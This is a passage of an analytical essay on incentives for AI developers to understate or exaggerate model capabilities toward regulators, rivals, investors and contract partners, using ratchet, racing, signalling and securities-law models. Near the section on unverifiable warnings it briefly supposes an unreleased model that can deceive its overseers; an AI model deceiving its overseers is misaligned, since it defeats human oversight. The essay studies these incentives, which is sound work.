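There are too few frontier models to show statistically whether developers cluster under a threshold, so French companies provide a better sample. Many French labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a shortage just above. It estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. So even a fairly modest burden can visibly change what firms do or report.

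A firm can stay below 50 employees by hiring fewer people or by reporting fewer than it has. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu compared different official records of firm size in *Under-reporting of Firm Size Around Size-dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), and attributed much of the clustering to under-reporting. Similarly, an AI developer can stay under a compute threshold by training a smaller model, which complies with the law and may be what the legislators wanted, or it can understate by training the larger model and reporting the smaller figure. An outsider who sees only the declared figures can't tell which the developer did.

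A developer can also benefit from understating its capabilities when there is no fixed threshold, if good performance now leads to tougher demands later. Weitzman (1980) analysed this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, using factories whose managers earn a bonus for beating a target. If a factory beats its target this year, the planner raises next year's, so managers learn to hold back.

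Suppose the manager earns a bonus of b for each extra unit of output, and the planner raises the next target by a fraction λ of any amount above the current one. The manager discounts future income at a rate of r a year. An extra unit earns b now, but makes later targets harder to beat. Adding up the discounted losses leaves an effective bonus of

b / (1 + λ/r)

If the planner raises the target by half of any surplus (λ = 0.5) and the manager discounts at 10% (r = 0.1), the effective bonus is one-sixth of b. The bonus shrinks if the planner reacts more strongly or the manager cares more about the future.

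The EU's Code could discourage AI developers from improving their tests for dangerous abilities. If one company finds a better way to elicit these abilities, its method may become the "state-of-the-art" elicitation that all developers are expected to use the next year. The company would then pay for more thorough tests, and its models would be more likely to cross its own thresholds. It might reasonably decide not to look for a better method, or not to publish one.

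A limit on how fast capabilities grow could instead lead a developer to exaggerate them at first and understate them later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let a federal body set such a limit. Suppose the limit were 20% a year, measured from the developer's last report. A developer that reported 60 networks could go up to 72, but one that reported 40 could go only to 48. A developer expecting rapid progress would therefore want a high starting figure, and might later understate any growth that exceeded the limit.

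### Designing rules that expect gaming

Economists and computer scientists have tried to design rules that make cheating unprofitable. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which caps what it can charge based on how its service performs on a sample of test data. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider that meets the requirement expects to earn back its fee and one that doesn't expects to lose money. Providers that don't meet the requirement then choose to stay out, even though the regulator can't see inside their models.

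For example, suppose entry costs $10 million, and the licence is worth $40 million if the sample looks good and nothing if it looks bad. A compliant provider that passes 90% of the time expects $36 million, so it enters. A non-compliant provider that passes 20% of the time expects only $8 million, so it stays away. The test can therefore keep non-compliant providers out even though it sometimes makes mistakes.

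The paper's main theorem is that regulators can design such licences if and only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convexity here means that a random mixture of two non-compliant services is also non-compliant. Otherwise, a provider can pass by mixing two non-compliant services.

A checklist can easily break this condition. Suppose a service may help with at most 30% of dangerous hacking requests and the same share of dangerous biology requests. Model A helps with 50% of the hacking requests and none of the biology ones, and model B does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to A or B at random helps with 25% of each kind and passes. The regulator could ban all such mixtures, but that would exclude some honest providers whose results look the same.

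This approach is seriously limited for dangerous capabilities, because a provider passes by doing badly, and any capable model can do badly on purpose. The paper's experiments concern fairness and models that rely on misleading patterns in data, where passing requires good performance, which is hard to fake on a sample the provider hasn't seen. For dangerous capabilities, the licences are therefore useful only if the evidence comes from the service that customers use, or from later discoveries about what the model can do. They wouldn't reveal the abilities of a model that the developer uses only internally.

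### When a developer would rather sound dangerous

A developer sometimes gains from stricter rules because they hurt its rivals more. Suppose new safeguards cost every developer $50 million. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 25% for one earning $200 million. If the smaller company closes and the larger one makes $80 million from its former customers, the larger company comes out $30 million ahead. It would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger of the models the rule covers, including its own.

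In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Anthropic rejected the charge and pointed to its support for SB 53, which spares companies earning less than $500 million a year from the heaviest duties. That is a reasonable defence for SB 53, since a rule that exempts small rivals would do little to drive them out. The reported federal framework also leaves out open models and, probably, many less advanced developers.

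Licensing would give this strategy more scope, because newcomers would need permission before selling anything. Hashim and colleagues describe another bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Secret rules may also favour established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the federal framework, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes a scholar who warned that voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents.

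A developer may even overstate and understate capabilities at the same time, telling legislators that frontier models are dangerous enough to need licences while telling the regulator that its own latest model falls just below the threshold. The overstatement is easier to check, because the regulator can ask for a demonstration.

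## What rivals would do if they knew

Rivals can change their own plans when they learn what a developer's models can do, though they can't fine the developer or delay its launch. The payoff condition accounts for these reactions with C, the developer's gain from rivals not knowing. C can be negative, because a developer sometimes does better when everyone knows it is ahead.

### Reasons to hide a lead and reasons to show it

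The most obvious reason to hide a lead is that rivals may speed up. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Three years later, OpenAI declared its own code red after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its competitors.

Rivals may also copy a stronger model by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, which is called distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information to detect it. Keeping a model in house prevents distillation even if the developer announces what the model can do. But rivals still learn from the announcement that a result is possible, so they can spend money pursuing it with less fear of failure. They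 may also learn whose researchers to recruit. A company that has clearly fallen behind might ask its government for subsidised computing power or for restrictions on the leader.

On the other hand, a rival that sees a large enough lead may give up and work on something else. Chip makers and government agencies prefer to work with the company they expect to win. A developer that shows it is very good at catching intruders may also suffer fewer attacks.

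These reasons conflict, and which matters more depends on how close the rivals are and what they can do with the information.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

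A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.7, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its rival could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. The rival would race, because winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. If the leader instead chose 0.6, the rival would have to go below 0.3 to overtake. Winning would then be worth slightly less than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win, so it would not race. The leader therefore settles on 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its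 lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this with two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows even its own. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams with e = 1.

| Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
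| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The bottom row shows why openness can be dangerous. When μ is 4 and capabilities are private, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below 2, since a stronger team is confident enough of winning without doing so. The winner's capability is below 2 only if both teams' are, which happens a quarter of the time. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is within 1 of it, which happens 44% of the time.

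The result depends on how much the teams dislike each other. When e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private, so openness is safer at those values.

### When winning is partly luck

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Research rarely works like this. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but made winning a matter of chance. If the two sides' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first side wins with probability

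e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, while rivals that discover they are close cut corners on safety. In the paper's main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities makes a disaster more likely than private knowledge does when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6. Below 6, it makes a disaster less likely, because a small advantage in speed is no longer worth much danger. If m is low enough, nobody cuts corners.

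It is hard to say how much a slight lead decides in AI, and so what value m should take. By August 2026, according to Fortune, Google's models had fallen behind again, less than a year after Gemini 3 had alarmed OpenAI. If leads are that brief, being slightly ahead probably decides little. It could decide a great deal if the leader's models were good enough at AI research to widen its lead. In a shorter account of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

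### What one developer gains

Both papers are about how much danger everyone faces when capabilities are known or unknown. A developer deciding what to reveal has the narrower concern of how rivals will respond to its own statement. It might keep quiet even if openness by everyone would make the race safer, or boast even if that made the race more dangerous.

Neither model includes lying, but the example of the two teams with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.7 shows how a lie could help the leader. When both teams know the truth, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.6. If the leader persuades its rival that its own capability is only 0.4, the rival thinks it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.1. The real leader can beat that score with a safety level of almost 0.9, so understating its capability raises its chance of a working AI from 60% to nearly 90%.

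Exaggerating its capability also helps the leader. If the rival believes the leader's capability is 1.2, it thinks the lead is too large to be worth challenging. The rival still takes some precautions, and the leader can win with a safety level of about 0.8. The leader does worse when its rival knows the race is close. A developer whose lead is publicly known to exceed 0.5 has no reason to understate its capability, since its rival has already given up.

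In this example, both lies also make a disaster less likely, which is slightly uncomfortable. I put little weight on this because it assumes the rival is fooled completely. A rival that expected leaders to play down their work would not relax when it saw a weak result. It might even race harder against a developer that really was behind, as the United States did in the 1950s when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

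### Looking weak before a contest

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) explains why a strong actor might accept a worse deal to look weak. In its model of a crisis between two states, one makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Only the state making the demand knows whether it is strong or weak. Before fighting, its opponent can pay for extra forces, which are worth the cost only against a strong enemy.

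While bargaining, the strong state wants its opponent to believe it is strong and concede more. But it also wants to seem weak in case bargaining fails, so that the opponent goes to war unprepared.

In the outcome Slantchev concentrates on, a weak state always makes a modest demand. A strong state sometimes makes a large demand, which the opponent is more likely to reject, and if the opponent rejects it, it also arms. At other times the strong state makes the same modest demand as a weak one. It can't do this too often, because the opponent would then treat modest demands as a sign of strength and arm anyway.

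Suppose that a state's extra forces would cut a strong enemy's chance of victory by 30 percentage points and a weak enemy's by 10, and that they cost the equivalent of 15 points. Arming is then worthwhile if the state thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its enemy is strong. If it initially puts that chance at 50%, a strong enemy can feign weakness a third of the time by making a modest demand. After a modest demand, the state puts the chance that its enemy is strong at exactly 25%, which is not quite enough to make it arm.

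A strong state feigns weakness less often when surprise is more valuable, because an opponent with more to lose from being caught out takes precautions on weaker evidence. If the opponent's extra forces would cut the strong state's chance of victory by 50 percentage points instead of 30, the opponent arms on a suspicion of just 12.5%, and the strong state can feign weakness only one time in seven. Feigning is also rarer if the opponent was more suspicious to begin with, and more common if preparing is expensive.

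Slantchev's historical case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking over North Korea, and a public show of strength might have deterred them. Instead it secretly moved in more than 300,000 soldiers, while the American command thought there were no more than about 70,000. When the Americans attacked in late November, the Chinese counter-attack shattered their offensive. China gained surprise but gave up the chance to deter the advance. Slantchev concedes that war may have been unavoidable by then, in which case China gave up very little.

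He argues that the same logic applies wherever a threat might prompt the other side to prepare and so weaken the threat. For AI companies, a surprise would have to be something rivals could have prepared for, but only over months. A developer expecting a breakthrough might buy up scarce chips before its rivals realise they need more. It might sign customers to three-year contracts on launch day. It could also use a strong internal model to speed up its research and have a much larger lead by the time rivals react. An impressive launch alone counts for less, because rivals can respond with their own.

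There would also have to be some earlier bargaining in which the developer gets worse terms because it seems weak. Suppose several companies are negotiating a joint limit on training, and one has an unusually strong internal model. It could demand generous terms, but doing so would reveal the model. If it expects the talks to fail, it may ask for what an ordinary competitor would ask for, so that it can still surprise its rivals later. I know of no evidence that an AI company has done this. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that surprises its rivals this year will find them harder to fool next year.

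### What rivals can counter and what they can copy

Another reason for secrecy, besides surprise, is that some capabilities stop working once an opponent knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a new tank, which still works after the enemy has seen it, with a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw, which the enemy can fix. A state can't use such a method to deter anyone while keeping it secret, but it may lose the method if it proves that it has it.

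Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, suggest that a government in a long peacetime rivalry consider how hard a capability would be to replace and how easily the opponent could counter it. Concealment makes sense when the capability is hard to replace and easy to counter, and their example is an alleged American programme of the 1980s for jamming Soviet military communications. Revelation makes sense when the government has other ways of doing the same thing and the opponent would be slow to respond. In 1983 the United States revealed that it could listen in on Soviet air defence, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner.

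By this reasoning, an AI developer has a good reason to hide a specific unpatched flaw that its model has found in a widely used program, because one software update would make the discovery worthless. It has less reason to hide that the model is good at finding flaws in general, because no single patch would counter that ability, though companies and governments can strengthen their defences.

A developer can also reveal an ability without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, objected that a state need not choose between revealing and concealing a capability, since it can show that it can hit ships at long range while keeping the technical details secret. Green and Long had made a similar point about stealth aircraft. The United States let the Soviets see how effective the aircraft were while apparently misleading them about the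 technology.

Businesses usually worry more about copying than about countermeasures. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models a firm that has found a cheaper way to make a product. The firm chooses whether to patent the method and how much of it to disclose. A competitor can use whatever is disclosed, but may have to pay damages if the method is patented.

When legal protection is weak, the firm's best choice depends on the size of the improvement:

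- It patents a small improvement and discloses all of it. Copying would save the competitor too little to be worth the legal risk.
- It patents a medium-sized improvement but discloses only part of it. The competitor copies that part, and the damages it expects to pay work like a licence fee.
- It doesn't patent a very large improvement and relies mainly on secrecy. The damages a court might award are too small to make up for handing over so much knowledge.

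AI training methods fit the assumption of weak protection quite well, because a developer would find it hard to prove that a rival had used its method in a model whose workings the rival keeps secret. So the theory suggests that developers would guard their most important training methods most closely, and that outsiders who judged a company's progress by its published papers could be badly misled.

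But Anton and Yao's firm benefits from looking efficient, because a competitor that knows it faces a low-cost producer will plan to produce less. In the outcomes they study, the competitor also works out the firm's true costs from what it discloses and whether it patents, so only the method stays secret. An AI company in the same position would publish impressive test results and say nothing about how it trained the model, which is roughly what the leading developers do.

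### Research papers and an early Claude

Accounts from scientists at Google DeepMind give some direct evidence of motive. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had tightened its rules for publishing research. Ars Technica carried the story as *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), in which three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made its Gemini models look bad. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a further passage about a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its papers on the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

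Anton and Yao would predict that DeepMind would hold back useful methods. Doing so makes the company look less advanced to anyone who judges it by its papers, but holding back papers that are unflattering to Gemini makes it look more capable than it is. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the researchers said it also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as competition. The delays are good evidence that rivals affect what DeepMind publishes, but not that it wants to seem weak.

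Anthropic's handling of the first Claude is closer to hiding a lead. An employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic later said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it released Claude once the gap with other public models had narrowed. If so, it was trying to avoid the kind of reaction that ChatGPT provoked at Google. Anthropic withheld the model, but there is no sign that it told anyone its models were weaker than they were. Its explanation is flattering and came after the fact, but the decision also put it at a commercial disadvantage, since OpenAI got to the market first.

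### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about a capability that both had kept quiet (Anthropic, 2026). In the preceding months, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the government coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

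The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, that newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected, and that they are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Green and Long's reasoning applies here, with one difference. A military planner hides a capability so that the enemy won't develop a countermeasure, but Anthropic and OpenAI want everyone to adopt the countermeasure, which is newer cryptography. They need to keep only the methods secret, and only until enough systems have switched. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the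 most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put few people at risk.

The different treatment of the two sets of findings supports the companies' explanation that the secrecy is for security. But the secrecy also helps them compete. A rival that doesn't know the methods can't tell whether a model found the weaknesses almost unaided in an afternoon or helped expert cryptographers over several months. It also can't estimate how quickly the models are improving without the dates. The rival does learn that such discoveries are possible, which may be the most useful thing to know when deciding whether to look for them.

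In the statement, the companies listed what they were withholding, so they did not understate their capabilities to its readers. Before the statement came out, someone relying on public information would have underestimated both companies' models, but the government would not have.

Announcing the findings jointly may also have made disclosure less risky. A company that reveals a breakthrough alone risks alerting a competitor that hasn't made it. Anthropic and OpenAI had each already found such weaknesses, so each had less to lose by telling the other.

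### Warnings that rivals cannot check

Some capabilities are worth disclosing because they are dangerous and other developers may soon have them too. A developer that hides such a capability from its rivals also hides the danger. But its rivals may not believe a warning, because the developer benefits if they slow down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this problem in a race between two AI laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting signs of catastrophic risk and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

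Rival laboratories can end up demanding too much evidence before they act. Suppose one would stop to fix a problem if it were 30% sure of a disaster, provided that its rival stopped too. If it expects the rival to carry on, it may wait until it is 80% sure. If the rival reasons the same way, both may carry on despite a compelling warning.

Showing a rival only the most alarming evidence makes the warning less credible. Like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, the rival will suspect that the results it wasn't shown were less striking, and it may discount the warning even if the danger is real. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

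How easy a claim is to check depends on the evidence. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The attack on AES is a subtler speed improvement, and checking it may take experts even with a computer-verified proof, because they have to confirm that the proof is of the right claim. The December findings are even harder for outsiders to check because the methods are secret. They are credible largely because two competitors made them separately and the government supported them.

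Most warnings about AI will not have that support. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can deceive its overseers, and the only proof is in tests of that model. To let a rival check, the developer would have to share the model or describe it in detail, which would reveal how advanced it is. If the developer gives a vague warning instead, the rival may doubt the danger but still conclude that the developer has something worth catching up with. In Ding's model, described earlier, a warning backed by evidence could make a rival speed up. A vague one could do the same without making the rival any more careful, so a developer unwilling to show its evidence may decide to say nothing.

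## Investors, customers and contracts

The strongest pressure against understatement is that a developer needs capital, customers and staff, which all tend to go to the company whose models look best.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing by selling shares at $83 each, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). If doubts about its models had lowered the share price by 1%, it would have raised about $813 million less. In the earlier example, the developer saved $300 million on safeguards and gained $100 million from its rivals' ignorance. A loss of $813 million would exceed that $400 million benefit, so understating would lose the developer money even with no chance of discovery.

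Investors may not react that precisely to one test result, though. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so even a company that investors had studied closely was hard to price.

Customers also notice when a developer falls behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the document Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. He put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. He considered this disappointing for Anthropic and partly blamed models that had compared poorly with rivals' in practice.

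Customers value some capabilities more than others. Few would choose a model for its ability to design pathogens, so a developer could understate that ability without losing many sales. Hacking ability is harder to understate, because the same skills help a model find bugs in a customer's code.

Meta was accused of inflating its results in April 2025, when it announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that ranked second on LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The announcement mentioned that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The public got a different version, which later ranked 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. A developer could similarly understate a model's capabilities by sending evaluators a weaker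 version than the one it releases.

### When a model is worth more out of sight

A developer can sometimes earn more by using a model than by selling access to it. Suppose it earns $10 million a day from running its chips for customers. Moving those chips to its own research for 30 days would cost it $300 million in lost sales. If that let it release the next model ten days earlier, and that model earned an extra $50 million a day, the developer would gain $500 million, or $200 million after subtracting the lost sales.

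Anthropic already uses Claude for over 80% of its production code, according to the investor research note *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the listing document that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Investors can reward a company for a model it keeps in house, but only if they know about it. When Anthropic was nearing a $1 trillion valuation, it still hadn't widely released Mythos, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted, but it had publicised what the model could do.

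Distillation is another reason to keep a model off the market. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If a model cost $2 billion to develop and a competitor could reproduce much of its ability from $20 million worth of answers, the developer might do better to sell only to vetted customers, or to hide the model's reasoning steps, which are especially useful for training a copy.

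A developer can take either precaution without making a false statement. Understating the capabilities of a model already on sale would do little to prevent copying, because a competitor can try the model for a few dollars before deciding whether to copy it. Distillation is therefore a much better reason to withhold than to understate.

Fear of a public backlash could lead a developer to understate its capabilities. A company selling AI to accounting firms might call its product an assistant rather than announce that it can do half the staff's work. But AI executives have often done the opposite. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, which also implied that employers could save a lot on wages.

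### Setting expectations that are easy to beat

Companies that report earnings every quarter have a well-documented reason to look slightly weaker than they are. For example, a company that will earn $0.95 a share would miss analysts' forecast of $1.00. If it hints that business is slow and analysts cut their forecast to $0.93, it beats the forecast with the same earnings.

In *The rewards to meeting or beating earnings expectations* (2002), Eli Bartov, Dan Givoly and Carla Hayn tested whether companies benefit from talking down analysts' forecasts and then meeting or beating them. Using American companies' results from 1983 to 1997, they compared companies whose earnings had differed by similar amounts from what analysts expected early in the quarter. Those that met or beat the final forecast had share returns almost 3% higher over the quarter than those that missed it. The premium was smaller,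 but did not disappear, when the company had probably talked the forecast down.

Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki found in *The walk-down to beatable analyst forecasts* (2004) that analysts' forecasts fell to beatable levels most clearly when the company or its managers went on to sell shares after announcing earnings. The sellers wanted forecasts low so that the results would be a good surprise just before the sale.

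Managers can also gain personally from a low share price. Stock options usually let an executive buy shares later at the price on the day of the award, so a low price that day makes the options more valuable. David Aboody and Ron Kasznik (2000) studied 2,039 option awards to chief executives at 572 companies with fixed award schedules. Share prices and analysts' forecasts moved as if the executives had delayed good news until after the award and hurried out bad news before it.

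In both cases the company or the executive gains only when the good news comes out, so the motive lasts weeks or months rather than years. A developer might play down a model in April to make its June launch more impressive. That would do investors little lasting harm, but it could badly mislead a regulator deciding in May whether the model needed safeguards.

### The contract that turned on artificial general intelligence

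Some contracts give one party money or rights when a model reaches a certain level of capability, so the parties have opposite interests in how the model is assessed. The best-documented case is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Their contract, which became public this year in Elon Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). OpenAI's board decided when a system met this definition. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati explained in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft had access to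 the technology until 2030 unless the board declared AGI and cut it off. OpenAI therefore gained from a high assessment of its systems, and Microsoft from a low one.

A 2023 agreement made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI early. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, one of those investors. By 2025, each company's view of AGI matched its financial interest. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI's executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted it was possible.

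In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But a verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft also had some interest in a high assessment, because it owned 27% of OpenAI, a stake that Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion. If a high assessment raised OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would gain about $13.5 billion on paper.

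The panel could only catch exaggeration, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. But OpenAI also had a reason to understate its capabilities, because Microsoft's research rights covered models intended only for internal use. Telling Microsoft about an impressive internal model would have shown a competitor what to ask for. The contract rewarded OpenAI for reaching AGI and also for playing down anything short of it, though nothing public suggests that OpenAI played down its models.

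OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of these incentives in April 2026. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but only until 2030 and up to a cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI described the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft still benefits when OpenAI's products sell. In the quarter to September, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, or about 11%, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

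Other contracts could reward a low capability assessment more directly. An insurer might charge more to cover a model that can break into 60 networks than one that can break into 40. A developer that lied to get the lower premium would take a large risk, because an insurer can often refuse to pay a claim if the customer misrepresented what was being insured.

### What a company must tell its investors

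American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, whether by overstating their capabilities or understating them. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements about material facts (those a reasonable investor would consider important). It also bans half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break this part of the rule. A developer that never mentions its best internal model is therefore usually safe under Rule 10b-5, but one that falsely calls its public model its best could be liable.

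The closest precedent is the case of Texas Gulf Sulphur, which found rich ore in Ontario in 1963 and kept the find secret while it bought the surrounding land. An appeals court accepted the land purchases as a legitimate reason for secrecy. When rumours spread in April 1964, the company issued a press release playing down the find. Four days later it announced that it had found at least 25 million tons of ore. A court later ruled that the press release was misleading, and some shareholders who had sold after it came out won damages.

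Rule 10b-5 covers private companies too, but a public listing adds duties. Buyers can sue over a false statement in the listing document without proving the company meant to deceive them. After the listing, the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify regular reports. Shareholders can also sue as a group without each proving they read the misleading statement, because courts presume that it affected the market price.

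Another rule, Regulation FD, bars listed companies from giving material information to selected investors before everyone else, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. This makes it much harder for a listed developer to publish a score of 40 and privately tell investors it is 60. The rule doesn't stop the developer from reporting the 60 to a regulator in confidence.

Enforcement against AI companies has so far focused on exaggerated claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers for overstating their use of AI.

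### Anthropic's warnings to shareholders

Anthropic's listing document has 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Length is weak evidence of candour, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought the document played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He seems to have been right about the sacrifices, since Anthropic announced its pause on new releases twelve days after pricing its shares.

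The pause shows why unreleased models are awkward for a listed developer. An internal model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is good news about Anthropic's research, but investors also need to know whether the company will ever sell it. If a developer has already decided to hold back its best models, a prospectus that describes this only as a possibility could be misleading.

In 2018, Alphabet told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed, even though it knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data. An appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't warn that its models "could" help attackers if its own tests show that they already do.

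A developer that gives investors and regulators different accounts takes on even more legal risk. Suppose it tells California that its model broke into 40 networks and tells investors that it broke into 60. If 60 is correct, the developer has misled the state and hidden from investors the risk of being punished for it. If 40 is correct, it has exaggerated to investors. California keeps the reports confidential, but a court could still order the developer to produce its own copies. Both figures can be honest if they come from different versions of the model or different elicitation methods, and the developer says so.

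### How much the market's opinion matters

A developer that needs money soon has the most to gain from looking strong, so it is more likely to exaggerate its capabilities. It might lower expectations for a few weeks before a launch, but it needs to look strong when investors decide whether to fund it.

A company with plenty of cash can wait longer for recognition. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before the listing. But he put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which it can't meet without years of sales or more investment. Cash made it easier for Anthropic to pause its releases, but the company still needs customers and investors to believe in its models.

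A developer owned by a larger company, as Google DeepMind is by Alphabet, doesn't sell its own shares. Alphabet's investors also care about search and advertising, so one evaluation result is less likely to move the share price or to count as material. The developer therefore risks less by understating a narrow, dangerous ability. DeepMind still has to convince Alphabet's managers that it deserves scarce chips, but like Weitzman's factory managers, it might show slightly less than it can do if this year's success would raise next year's target.

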